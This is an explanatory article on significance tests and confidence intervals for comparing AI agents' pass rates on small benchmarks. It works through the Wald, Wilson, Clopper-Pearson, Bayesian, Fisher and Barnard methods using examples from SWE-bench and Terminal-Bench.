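# Significance testing for pass-rate differences between AI agents on small benchmarks

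## What does a significance test say about two pass rates?

A significance test is a statistical procedure for judging whether an observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce. When testers evaluate AI agents, the difference is usually between two pass rates. They give two agents the same tasks and rank the agents by the share each completes. Many benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, so agents ranked next to each other are often only a handful of tasks apart, and a little luck can rank the weaker agent higher.

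### Agents, tasks and benchmark sizes

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call this software the scaffold, which manages the state of the work, gives the model its tools and turns the model's output into actions. The same model in two scaffolds has to count as two agents, because the results can differ widely. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton-hosted leaderboard of 50 software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its high reasoning setting completes 72% of the tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another.

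A task is one item in a benchmark, which the agent either passes or fails. In SWE-bench Verified, each task comes from an issue (typically a bug report) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue and edits the code, and unit tests then determine whether the repair works, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. A run is one attempt by an agent at every task in a benchmark, and the pass rate is the share of tasks the agent passes.

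SWE-bench Verified is large for an agent benchmark, with 500 tasks at its release (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Version 2.0 of *Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 89. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset of Hardy and colleagues have between 33 and 307 tasks, including the airline part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench (50), ScienceAgentBench (102), the general-assistance benchmark GAIA (165) and the web-navigation benchmark Online-Mind2Web (300). Testers do not always use every task. Epoch AI scores agents on 484 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two published pass rates on the same benchmark may therefore have different denominators.

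On benchmarks this small, the leading agents are separated by very few tasks. The top two entries on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* scored 72% and 68%, a gap of two tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, a gap of less than half a task. A gap smaller than one task is possible only because the testers had each agent attempt tasks several times.

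A significance test takes the pass marks as given and cannot correct errors in them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. When marks are wrong in this way, even a highly significant result shows only that two agents differ in how often they pass the benchmark's tests.

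### The number of passes as a binomial count

Suppose an agent passes any given task with probability p, and suppose its result on one task has no bearing on its result on another. With three tasks, the probability that it passes the first two and fails the third is p × p × (1 − p). Two passes can also fall on the first and third tasks or on the second and third, each with the same probability, so the chance of exactly two passes is 3p²(1 − p). The same reasoning works for n tasks and k passes. Every particular pattern with k passes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) such patterns. Hence

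P(k passes) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the binomial distribution. Each task adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it contributes a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Means add, and so do variances when the tasks are independent, so the number of passes over n tasks has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, analysts substitute the observed pass rate and call the result the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for pass/fail scores.

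An agent with a true pass rate of 70% passes an average of 35 tasks on a 50-task benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3.2 tasks, or 6.5 percentage points. Even the most likely result, exactly 35 passes, occurs only about 12% of the time. If two such agents are compared, a two-task lead is smaller than the standard deviation of either agent's score. On 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.0 percentage points, because ten times as many tasks shrink it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Many textbook formulas also approximate the binomial distribution of passes with a bell curve, which fails on some small benchmarks.

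Independence is an assumption that tasks from one code repository may well violate. Using a single pass probability p for all tasks looks even less realistic, since every benchmark has easy and hard items. Whether that matters depends on where we assume the tasks come from.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, power and interval

Suppose an agent is known from long use to pass half of all tasks of a certain kind. Its developers modify it and test the new version on ten new tasks of that kind, and it passes nine. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that the modification changed nothing and p is still 0.5. Under that assumption, the binomial formula gives a probability of 10/1,024 for nine passes and 1/1,024 for ten. One pass and zero passes are just as extreme in the other direction and have the same probabilities. The four probabilities add up to 22/1,024, or about 0.021. This total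 is the p-value, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

The significance level is the threshold the analyst sets beforehand, usually 5% by convention. If the p-value is at or below it, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and a test at the 5% level should have a Type I error rate of at most 5%. In the toy case, the test rejects at zero, one, nine or ten passes, so its Type I error rate is 2.1%. Also rejecting at two and eight passes would raise the rate to 10.9%, which is over the limit.

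The opposite mistake, failing to reject a false null hypothesis, is a Type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding this error when the real difference has a given size. If the modification had raised the agent's pass rate from 50% to 80%, ten tasks would produce the nine or more passes needed for a significant result only 38% of the time, so the test would miss this large improvement more often than not. A non-significant result on a small benchmark is therefore poor evidence that two agents are equally good.

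In a comparison of two agents, the null hypothesis is usually that both have the same true pass rate. This shared rate is unknown, which makes the calculation harder, but the p-value still means the same thing.

A p-value of 0.021 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null is true, though people often read it that way. That probability also depends on how plausible the null was before the test and on the test's power. If developers try 100 modifications, of which 80 do nothing and 20 help, using a test with a 5% Type I error rate and 50% power, they can expect 4 significant results from the useless modifications and 10 from the useful ones, so 29% of the significant results are false. If only 5 of the 100 modifications help, the false share rises to about two thirds, even though the Type I error rate is still 5%.

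A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true difference between two pass rates. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. Miller computes the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. An interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant result at the 5% level, provided the interval and the test use the same method. In an example Miller invented, one model trails another by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions, with an interval from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these data which model is better. It is more informative than "not significant" because it also shows that the first model could be seven points behind.

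### The same tasks again, or other tasks?

"Chance" in these definitions can refer to two things, and a test result means little until the analyst has chosen between them. The fixed-suite question is whether the gap would persist if both agents attempted the same tasks again, so the only source of chance is the agents' variability from attempt to attempt. The population question is whether the gap would persist on other tasks of the same kind, so the selection of tasks is also a source of chance. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, calls the corresponding quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

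Uneven task difficulty explains why the answers diverge. If someone draws tasks at random from a large pool, then before the draw each task has the same chance of being passed, namely the pool average, and the binomial formula holds despite the mixture of easy and hard items. If the tasks are fixed, each has its own probability pᵢ, and the variance of the number of passes is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

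where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. The last term is never negative, so the count varies less than the binomial formula implies, and the more unequal the tasks, the less it varies. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes the extreme case. Half the tasks always succeed and half never do; every rerun then gives exactly 50%, while the binomial formula still reports its maximum spread.

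Real benchmarks can come fairly close to that. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. An interval that treated all 495 of a model's attempts as independent was too narrow for new problems by a factor of about 2.05 (the median across models) and too wide for the same problems by a factor of 1.96. These models wrote a single program per attempt, at a setting that keeps randomness low. Agents that take hundreds of steps may well be less consistent, which would bring the answers for new problems and for the same problems closer together.

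Papers differ in what they hold fixed when estimating uncertainty. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the mathematics platform MathArena, checks its intervals by holding the questions fixed and simulating 1,000 fresh evaluations, which addresses the fixed-suite question. *CodeLift* (2026), on training software-repair agents, instead resamples the issues and holds the recorded attempts fixed. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists its top two agents at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. Before using those margins, a reader needs to know whether they describe variation from repeated attempts or from the choice of tasks.

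Ye considers the fixed suite the right target for reporting on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the population the right target when the problems represent a wider class of work. Miller takes the population view throughout, treating questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". The population view better suits anyone choosing an agent to use, since the agent's future work will not consist of benchmark items.

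Treating the tasks as a sample from a wider population has a weakness, though, because benchmark tasks are rarely drawn at random. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on a website, and they concede that calling these a sample from a population is an idealisation. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects and passed a screening by human annotators. Its 50-task Mini version is an exception because it is a random subset of the 500, which are therefore a real population. An interval for the wider population accounts only for the luck of a random draw, so no formula based on n can detect whether the benchmark's creators favoured a kind of task that suits one agent.

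### Is a score on a fixed suite known exactly?

Some evaluators hold that a score on a fixed suite needs no uncertainty interval. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) ran eight model configurations once each on 206 office tasks. The best passed 69 and the runner-up 61. The paper reports intervals calculated as if the tasks had been sampled, but says the pass rate on the fixed suite is "already known exactly".

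This is correct as a description of that run, in which the leading configuration passed exactly 69 of 206 tasks. But a single run can only estimate the agent's average over many runs on the same tasks. Singh and colleagues say that their intervals leave out the variability of the agents and of the language model that graded part of the work. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, one Claude Opus 4.1 entry rests on two runs, which scored 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks. One of these runs cost nearly twice as much as the other, so conditions may not have been identical, and a Claude Haiku 4.5 entry scored 24% in both of its runs. Still, seven tasks is more than three times the gap between the leaderboard's top two agents, each of which has one run.

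Suites also change. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and repaired 19 others, and its maintainers require new runs for the new version. An exact score on the old suite therefore describes a set of tasks that the leaderboard no longer uses. The exact count also does not settle the population question, which is what readers have in mind when they conclude that one agent "is better at" office work.

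### Two agents on 300 tasks

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each attempt the same 300 tasks once. A passes 96 tasks (32%) and B passes 81 (27%), so A leads by 15 tasks, or five percentage points. The following counts group the tasks by whether each agent passed or failed.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 66 | 30 | 96 |
| A fails | 15 | 189 | 204 |
| Total | 81 | 219 | 300 |

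Both agents pass 66 tasks and neither passes 189. Of the remaining 45, A alone passes 30 and B alone passes 15. These counts cannot be worked out from the totals of 96 and 81, because with the same totals, the number of tasks that both agents pass could be anywhere from 0 to 81. An analyst who has only the two published percentages therefore has to use a different test from one who has the task-by-task results.

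## When does the normal approximation fail for one agent's pass rate?

Miller's interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is the textbook interval for a single pass rate. Statisticians call it the Wald interval. For an agent that passes k of n tasks, with an observed pass rate p̂ = k/n, its limits are

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. For an agent that passes a third or a half of several hundred tasks, the approximation is good. It fails for an agent that passes only a handful of tasks, or fails only a handful.

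### Five passes, and none

Suppose an agent passes 5 of 200 tasks, or 2.5%. The standard error is √(0.025 × 0.975/200), or 1.10 percentage points, and the Wald interval runs from 0.3% to 4.7%. That interval includes 0.5%, yet an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass five or more of 200 tasks only about 0.4% of the time. The Wilson interval, whose formula is given below, runs from 1.1% to 5.7% for the same result.

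With one, two or three passes in 200 tasks, the lower Wald limit is negative, which is impossible for a pass rate. With no passes, p̂ and its standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, wrongly implying that the agent can never pass a task of this kind. An agent with a true pass rate of 1% fails all 200 tasks with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%, and the Wald interval then misses the true rate. It also misses in the 0.1% of runs with eight or more passes, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 86.5% of the time.

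The arithmetic is the same with passes and failures swapped. An agent that passes 195 of 200 tasks gets a Wald interval from 95.3% to 99.7%, and one that passes all 200 gets an interval of zero width at 100%. The problem will become more common as agents approach a perfect score on a benchmark. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports real results from LangChain's 20-question tool-use benchmark in which some Wald intervals have zero width and others extend below 0% or above 100%.

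Very low counts also occur when evaluators split a benchmark into categories. In the email benchmark by Singh and colleagues, seven tasks involve four different parts of the office software, and two configurations, GPT-5.4-reasoning and o3, passed none of them. The Wilson interval for zero passes in seven tasks extends to 35%, so the result is consistent with an agent that completes a third of such tasks. Two other configurations passed none of the 206 tasks, which gives an upper Wilson limit of 1.8%, but neither made any tool calls. This suggests a fault in the set-up, which a confidence interval does not account for.

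### Why the coverage falls short

One cause is that the Wald formula uses the same few passes to estimate both the pass rate and its standard error. Take an agent with a true rate of 2.5%, which passes five of 200 tasks on average. If it passes only two, the estimated standard error drops from 1.1 points to 0.7, and the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which excludes the true rate. If it passes eight, the standard error rises to 1.4 points and the interval contains 2.5%. The interval is too high to include 2.5% only if the agent passes 12 or more tasks. Two or fewer passes happen 12.1% of the time and 12 or more happen 0.5% of the time, so the coverage is 87.4%.

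The binomial distribution is also skewed when passes are rare, because a count cannot go below zero but can go well above its average. At a true rate of 1% on 200 tasks, the average is 2 passes and the standard deviation is 1.4. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put about 8% of its probability on negative counts.

Finally, the number of passes is discrete. The coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate, so it jumps whenever a count's interval stops containing it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated these jumps exactly. On 100 tasks, the Wald interval's coverage falls from 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%. It falls because six passes give an interval with an upper limit of 10.65%, and an agent with a true rate near 10.7% passes exactly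 six tasks about 4% of the time.

Adding tasks does not always improve coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 tasks but 79.2% with 592, because the interval for a single pass then ends just below 0.5%. Coverage can also fall when passes are less rare. At a true rate of 20%, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 94.6% on 30 tasks and 92.8% on 98. They attribute more of the error in two-sided intervals to discreteness than to skewness, though skewness can matter more in one-sided intervals. The same three statisticians confirmed the poor coverage theoretically in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002).

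### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but repairs the standard error. It contains every candidate rate p for which the observed rate is no more than z standard errors away, with the standard error worked out from p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

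Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the Wilson interval is almost exactly the pass rate the agent would have had with two extra passes and two extra failures. With no passes, the limits are 0 and z²/(n + z²), which is 1.9% for 200 tasks. The interval always has some width and stays between 0% and 100%. For a simpler calculation by hand, analysts can add two passes and two failures to the data and then use the Wald formula. This is the Agresti-Coull interval, and for 5 passes in 200 it gives 0.9% to 5.9%.

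The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5%:

P(X ≥ k | p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_upper) = 0.025.

With no passes, the lower limit is zero and the second equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 1.8% for 200 tasks. If the count is binomial, the coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, but it is often well above 95%, which makes the interval correspondingly wide.

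A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, because the calculation is then simple: a Beta(a, b) prior and k passes on n tasks give a posterior, the updated distribution, of

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The middle 95% of the posterior is the 95% credible interval. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. Setting a = b = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, and the resulting Jeffreys interval for 5 passes in 200 is 1.0% to 5.4%. The Bayesian approach is attractive because it gives the probability that the true rate lies in a given range, which people want to know and a confidence interval does not provide. For example, after no passes in 200 tasks and with a uniform prior, there is a 13.3% probability that the agent's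 true rate is above 1%. However, the analyst has to defend the prior, which has most influence when there are few tasks.

The table compares four of these methods on 200 tasks. The last two columns give the exact coverage for agents with true pass rates of 1% and 2.5%.

| Method | 5 passes | 0 passes | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.3% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
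| Wilson | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0% to 1.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.8% to 5.7% | 0% to 1.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |

The Wilson interval's coverage also drops to about 84% at true rates just below 0.18/n, which on 200 tasks means an agent that passes fewer than one task in a thousand. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts with true rates from 50% to 95%. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 texts and a true rate of 95%. The Wald interval's coverage was consistently below 95%.

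Statisticians disagree about whether an interval must guarantee its stated coverage. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations, and the simpler Agresti-Coull interval for more. Several statisticians objected in comments published with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!", and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked why too much coverage should count as equally bad as too little. They favoured newer exact intervals, which keep the guarantee and are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that these can still be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson interval, and that most statistical models are only approximately true anyway, so a strict guarantee implies more precision than the data have.

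The reply is persuasive for agent benchmarks, because tasks are rarely a random sample or fully independent. The guarantee justifies Clopper-Pearson's wider interval when someone will rely on a limit, such as a claim that an agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than 2% of tasks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a tool for checking whether an updated agent has become worse, uses Wilson as the main interval and Clopper-Pearson for formal guarantees.

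### Do the textbook rules for minimum counts work?

Textbooks usually attach a condition to the Wald interval, and Brown and colleagues found several versions of it in 11 popular textbooks. Some require np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of passes and failures, to be at least 5 (or 10). Others apply the same thresholds to np(1 − p) or to the observed counts. One requires at least 50 observations unless p is very small.

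The agent with a true rate of 2.5% on 200 tasks has five expected passes, which exactly meets the first condition, but the Wald interval's coverage is only 87.4%. Even as n grows, requiring at least five expected passes and five expected failures still allows true rates at which the Wald interval's coverage is only 87.0%. Requiring at least ten of each raises that figure to 90.5%. The corresponding figures for the Wilson interval are 93.6% and 93.8%. The Wald interval's coverage can also be too low when the true rate is 50%. It is 95.1% with 17 tasks, 90.4% with 18, and 91.9% with 40, where the expected counts are 20 passes and 20 failures.

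Rules about expected counts also cannot be checked, because nobody knows the true rate. Rules about observed counts are easy to check, but Brown and colleagues consider them meaningless, because coverage is a property of a method over all possible results and the rule selects among those results. One could read such a rule more charitably as an instruction to switch methods, for example to use the Wilson interval below five passes and the Wald interval otherwise. In the 2.5% example this mixture has 98.9% coverage, because the Wald interval mostly fails at counts of two or fewer, where the analyst now uses Wilson. Read this way, the rule is a reasonable warning sign, but an analyst who already has the Wilson formula gains nothing by switching back to Wald at five passes.

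### Simulations of small language-model benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters for evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated all of this five times. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

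With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. Coverage stayed close to 95% at every benchmark size for the Wilson interval and the Beta interval with a uniform prior. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did about as badly as Wald. It draws n results at random from the agent's own n results, with repeats allowed, and records the pass rate. It does this thousands of times (10,000 in these simulations) and takes the middle 95% of the recorded rates as the interval. Because it only reuses observed results, an agent that passed nothing has no passes in any resample, and the interval again has zero width. Anglin likewise found the basic bootstrap among the least accurate methods, and improved it by adding one or two artificial passes and as many artificial failures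 before resampling. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, also based on simulations. The accompanying software uses Wilson by default for pass/fail data.

Bowyer and colleagues went on to three harder cases.

- **Clustered questions.** Several questions share a text or a source, and a model finds some groups easier than others. Wald intervals covered too little, and so did Wald intervals with the standard correction for clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated coverage at all sizes.
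- **Two models, unpaired.** The analyst has two totals and no question-by-question results. Wald intervals for the difference fell far short on small benchmarks. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test, which avoids the bell curve, were too wide, and Bayesian intervals were close to the target.
- **Two models, paired.** Both models answer the same questions, and their results are usually positively correlated. All the non-Bayesian intervals again covered too little on small benchmarks.

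Based on these results, they recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for a single model and Bayesian intervals for comparisons and clustered data. When both models answered the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian version that uses the pairing. The slowest calculation took 200 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

The Bayesian intervals' success in the main simulations is less impressive than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distributions they used as priors. When the two match, a correctly computed 95% credible interval must cover the truth 95% of the time on average. In further simulations where they differed, the Beta intervals for a single model tended to be too wide on small benchmarks, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of questions grew. Across all the settings, the Bayesian intervals generally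 did no worse than those based on the CLT and often did better. The recommendation therefore stands, but it rests more on the further simulations than on the main ones.

Some of the simulated conditions were also harsher than those in a typical agent comparison. In the clustered case, the correlation between two questions in the same group averaged about 0.6, so ten questions about one text carried little more information than one or two. In the comparisons, the two models' true rates differed by 33 points on average, whereas neighbours on a leaderboard differ by a few points. When Bowyer and colleagues set the two rates equal in the paired case, the Bayesian and CLT-based intervals had very similar coverage. This case determines the Type I error rate, because the null hypothesis is that the rates are equal. The Bayesian intervals did better when the true rates differed, which matters for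 estimating the size of the gap.

In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian method for paired pass/fail data deteriorated beyond about 125 tasks. A likely reason is that the published code draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior, then keeps those that fit the data. As the number of tasks grows, fewer combinations fit, until the interval depends on a small number of draws. More draws or a better sampling method should fix this, but the code as published is a poor choice for a 300-task benchmark.

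### Is the approximation adequate for mid-range rates?

A defender of the Wald interval could argue that the approximation is adequate for most published agent scores on several hundred tasks, because those scores are not near 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues largely accept this. They write that they do not disagree with using the CLT where its assumptions hold, and they decline to name a number of questions at which it becomes safe. In their paper's full title, they advise against using it below "a few hundred datapoints", but their simulations stop at 100.

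The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, including the extreme ones. When every true rate is equally likely, every count from 0 to 100 passes is equally likely too. Two of those 101 counts, 0 and 100, produce a Wald interval of zero width, which always misses the true rate. They account for 2.0 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses, which is most of the 2.5-point excess over the intended 5. For the other 99 counts, the average coverage is about 94.4%.

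Exact calculations for single rates support the same conclusion. The 95% Wald interval contains the true rate 93.5% of the time for an agent with a true rate of 70% on 50 tasks, and about 95% of the time for one with a true rate of 32% on 300 tasks. In the running example, agent A passed 96 of 300 tasks and agent B passed 81. The Wald intervals are 26.7% to 37.3% for A and 22.0% to 32.0% for B, and the Wilson intervals are 27.0% to 37.5% and 22.3% to 32.3%. The limits differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points, or one task in 300, which is too little to change any sensible conclusion about either agent.

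The defence of the Wald interval holds for A and B, but it is a weak reason to prefer Wald. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, is just as good for mid-range scores, and does not break down when an agent passes only three tasks or as many as 298. Low counts also call for caution when comparing agents, both when one of the totals is small and when the agents differ on only a few tasks. The intervals for A and B overlap widely, but as Arawjo points out, reading overlapping error bars by eye does not show whether one agent is better. That takes a test or an interval for the difference itself.

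## Which test can be used when only the two totals are known?

Many leaderboards and papers publish only totals, such as 96 passes for A and 81 for B on 300 tasks. Several tests can be run on these totals alone. They give nearly the same result for A and B, but their results can differ when an agent passes very few tasks.

### The two-proportion z-test

The z-test divides the gap between two pass rates by the standard error of that gap. Each pass rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, and when the two counts are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. Under the null hypothesis both agents have the same p, so the best estimate of it pools all the results:

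p̄ = (k_A + k_B)/(n_A + n_B).

The test statistic is then

z = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)).

If the null hypothesis is true and the counts are not too small, z approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For A and B, p̄ is 177/600, or 29.5%, and the standard error is √(0.295 × 0.705 × 2/300), or 3.7 percentage points. The five-point gap gives z = 1.34 and a two-sided p-value of 0.18.

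Adding the variances is correct if each agent receives its own random draw of tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, the variance of the difference is

Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B).

The covariance is usually positive, because a task that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other. If the results of A and B were unrelated, both agents would pass about 26 of the same tasks (300 × 0.32 × 0.27), far fewer than the actual 66. The z-test leaves out the covariance, so its standard error is usually too large and its p-value too high. A significant z-test on shared tasks can therefore usually be trusted, but a non-significant one may only reflect the missing covariance. If the agents have complementary strengths, with each passing tasks the other fails, the covariance is negative and the z-test's p-value is too low.

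### Fisher's exact test

Suppose agent D passes 5 of 200 tasks and agent E passes none. With so few passes, many analysts use Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a normal approximation.

The test takes the total number of passes as given, here five in 400 attempts. If both agents have the same true pass rate, any five of the 400 attempts are equally likely to be the successful ones. The probability that D made k of the s passes is therefore

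C(n_D, k) C(n_E, s − k) / C(n_D + n_E, s).

For k = s = 5, this probability is C(200, 5)/C(400, 5), or 3.05%. The opposite result, in which E gets all five passes, has the same probability. No other split is as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.061. Fixing the total removes the unknown common pass rate from the calculation, which is its main advantage. The same calculation for A and B gives p = 0.21.

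Fisher's test keeps its Type I error rate at or below 5%, but often far below, because it treats the total number of passes as fixed, which leaves few possible results. Five passes can be split in only six ways, and even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.061, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. With six passes, a 6–0 split has a p-value of 0.030 and a 5–1 split has one of 0.22. If D and E both had a true pass rate of 1.25%, Fisher's test at the 5% level would reject only 0.8% of the time. The z-test would reject 4.5% of the time, so it is more accurate in this case.

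In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) had seven language models design instruments for neutron experiments. Each model attempted 16 tasks twice, once in a loop with tools and once in a single answer. Fisher's test showed no significant difference between the two set-ups for any model (p ≥ 0.22), and Ding and Do make no claim about which is better. Qwen3-32B passed three tasks with the loop and none without it, but with only three passes in total, Fisher's test could not have produced a p-value below 0.22.

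### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

The statistician George Barnard proposed an exact test that does not fix the total. It works as follows.

1. Choose a measure of how extreme a result is, such as the size of z.
2. Assume some common pass rate, and add up the binomial probabilities of every pair of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair. With 200 tasks per agent there are 201², or 40,401, possible pairs.
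3. Repeat this for all common pass rates from 0% to 100%, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

Taking the largest sum keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5%, whatever the true common rate is. Because the combined number of passes can vary, many more results are possible than in Fisher's test, so the actual error rate can come closer to 5% and power increases. Boschloo's test follows the same steps but measures extremeness by Fisher's p-value. It rejects whenever Fisher's test does, and in some other cases. To detect a difference between true rates of 3% and 20% with 80% power, Fisher's test needs 60 observations per group and Boschloo's needs 52.

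*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) uses the example of a cardiac arrest trial in which 7 of 34 children survived for 24 hours on a standard dose of epinephrine and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, and an exact test without a fixed total gives 0.028. The mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.030.

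Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to fix the total. Frank Yates argued in 1984 that the total gives almost no information about which group is better, so the analysis should treat it as fixed. He also thought that the case for the more powerful tests relied too heavily on a fixed 5% threshold, and that researchers should report the p-value instead. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) reports that most of the statisticians who discussed his paper agreed, including Barnard himself. However, *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the information lost by fixing the total at up to 26%.

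Tests that don't fix the total number of passes are the better default for agent benchmarks, because testers choose how many tasks to run but not how many the two agents will pass between them. Fay and Hunsberger recommend exact tests without a fixed total when power matters, and the mid-p version of Fisher's test when a strict guarantee on the error rate is not vital. The mid-p version can exceed its stated error rate, but the rate stayed at or below 5% in roughly 90% to 95% of the 3,125 simulated conditions in one set they cite.

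### An interval for the gap, and the probability that A is better

Robert Newcombe's interval for a difference combines the two agents' separate Wilson intervals. If these run from l_A to u_A and from l_B to u_B, the limits are

lower: (p̂_A − p̂_B) − √((p̂_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p̂_B)²)

upper: (p̂_A − p̂_B) + √((u_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − l_B)²).

The true gap is smaller than the observed one if A was lucky or B was unlucky, so the lower limit for the gap depends on how far A's rate is above its own lower limit and how far B's rate is below its own upper limit. The method combines these two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because variances add. For A and B the interval runs from −2.3 to 12.2 points, so B could be slightly better or A much better.

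Fagerland and colleagues calculated that Newcombe's interval has acceptable coverage with 40 or more observations per group, even when both rates are near 0% or 100%, while the Wald interval for a difference generally needs about 100. Like the z-test, Newcombe's interval assumes independent samples, so it is usually too wide when both agents attempted the same tasks.

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that A has the higher true pass rate. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(97, 205) for A and Beta(82, 220) for B. If the analyst draws a few thousand pairs of rates from these distributions, A's rate is higher in about 91% of them. For D and E, the probability is 98.5%, or 99.3% with Jeffreys priors.

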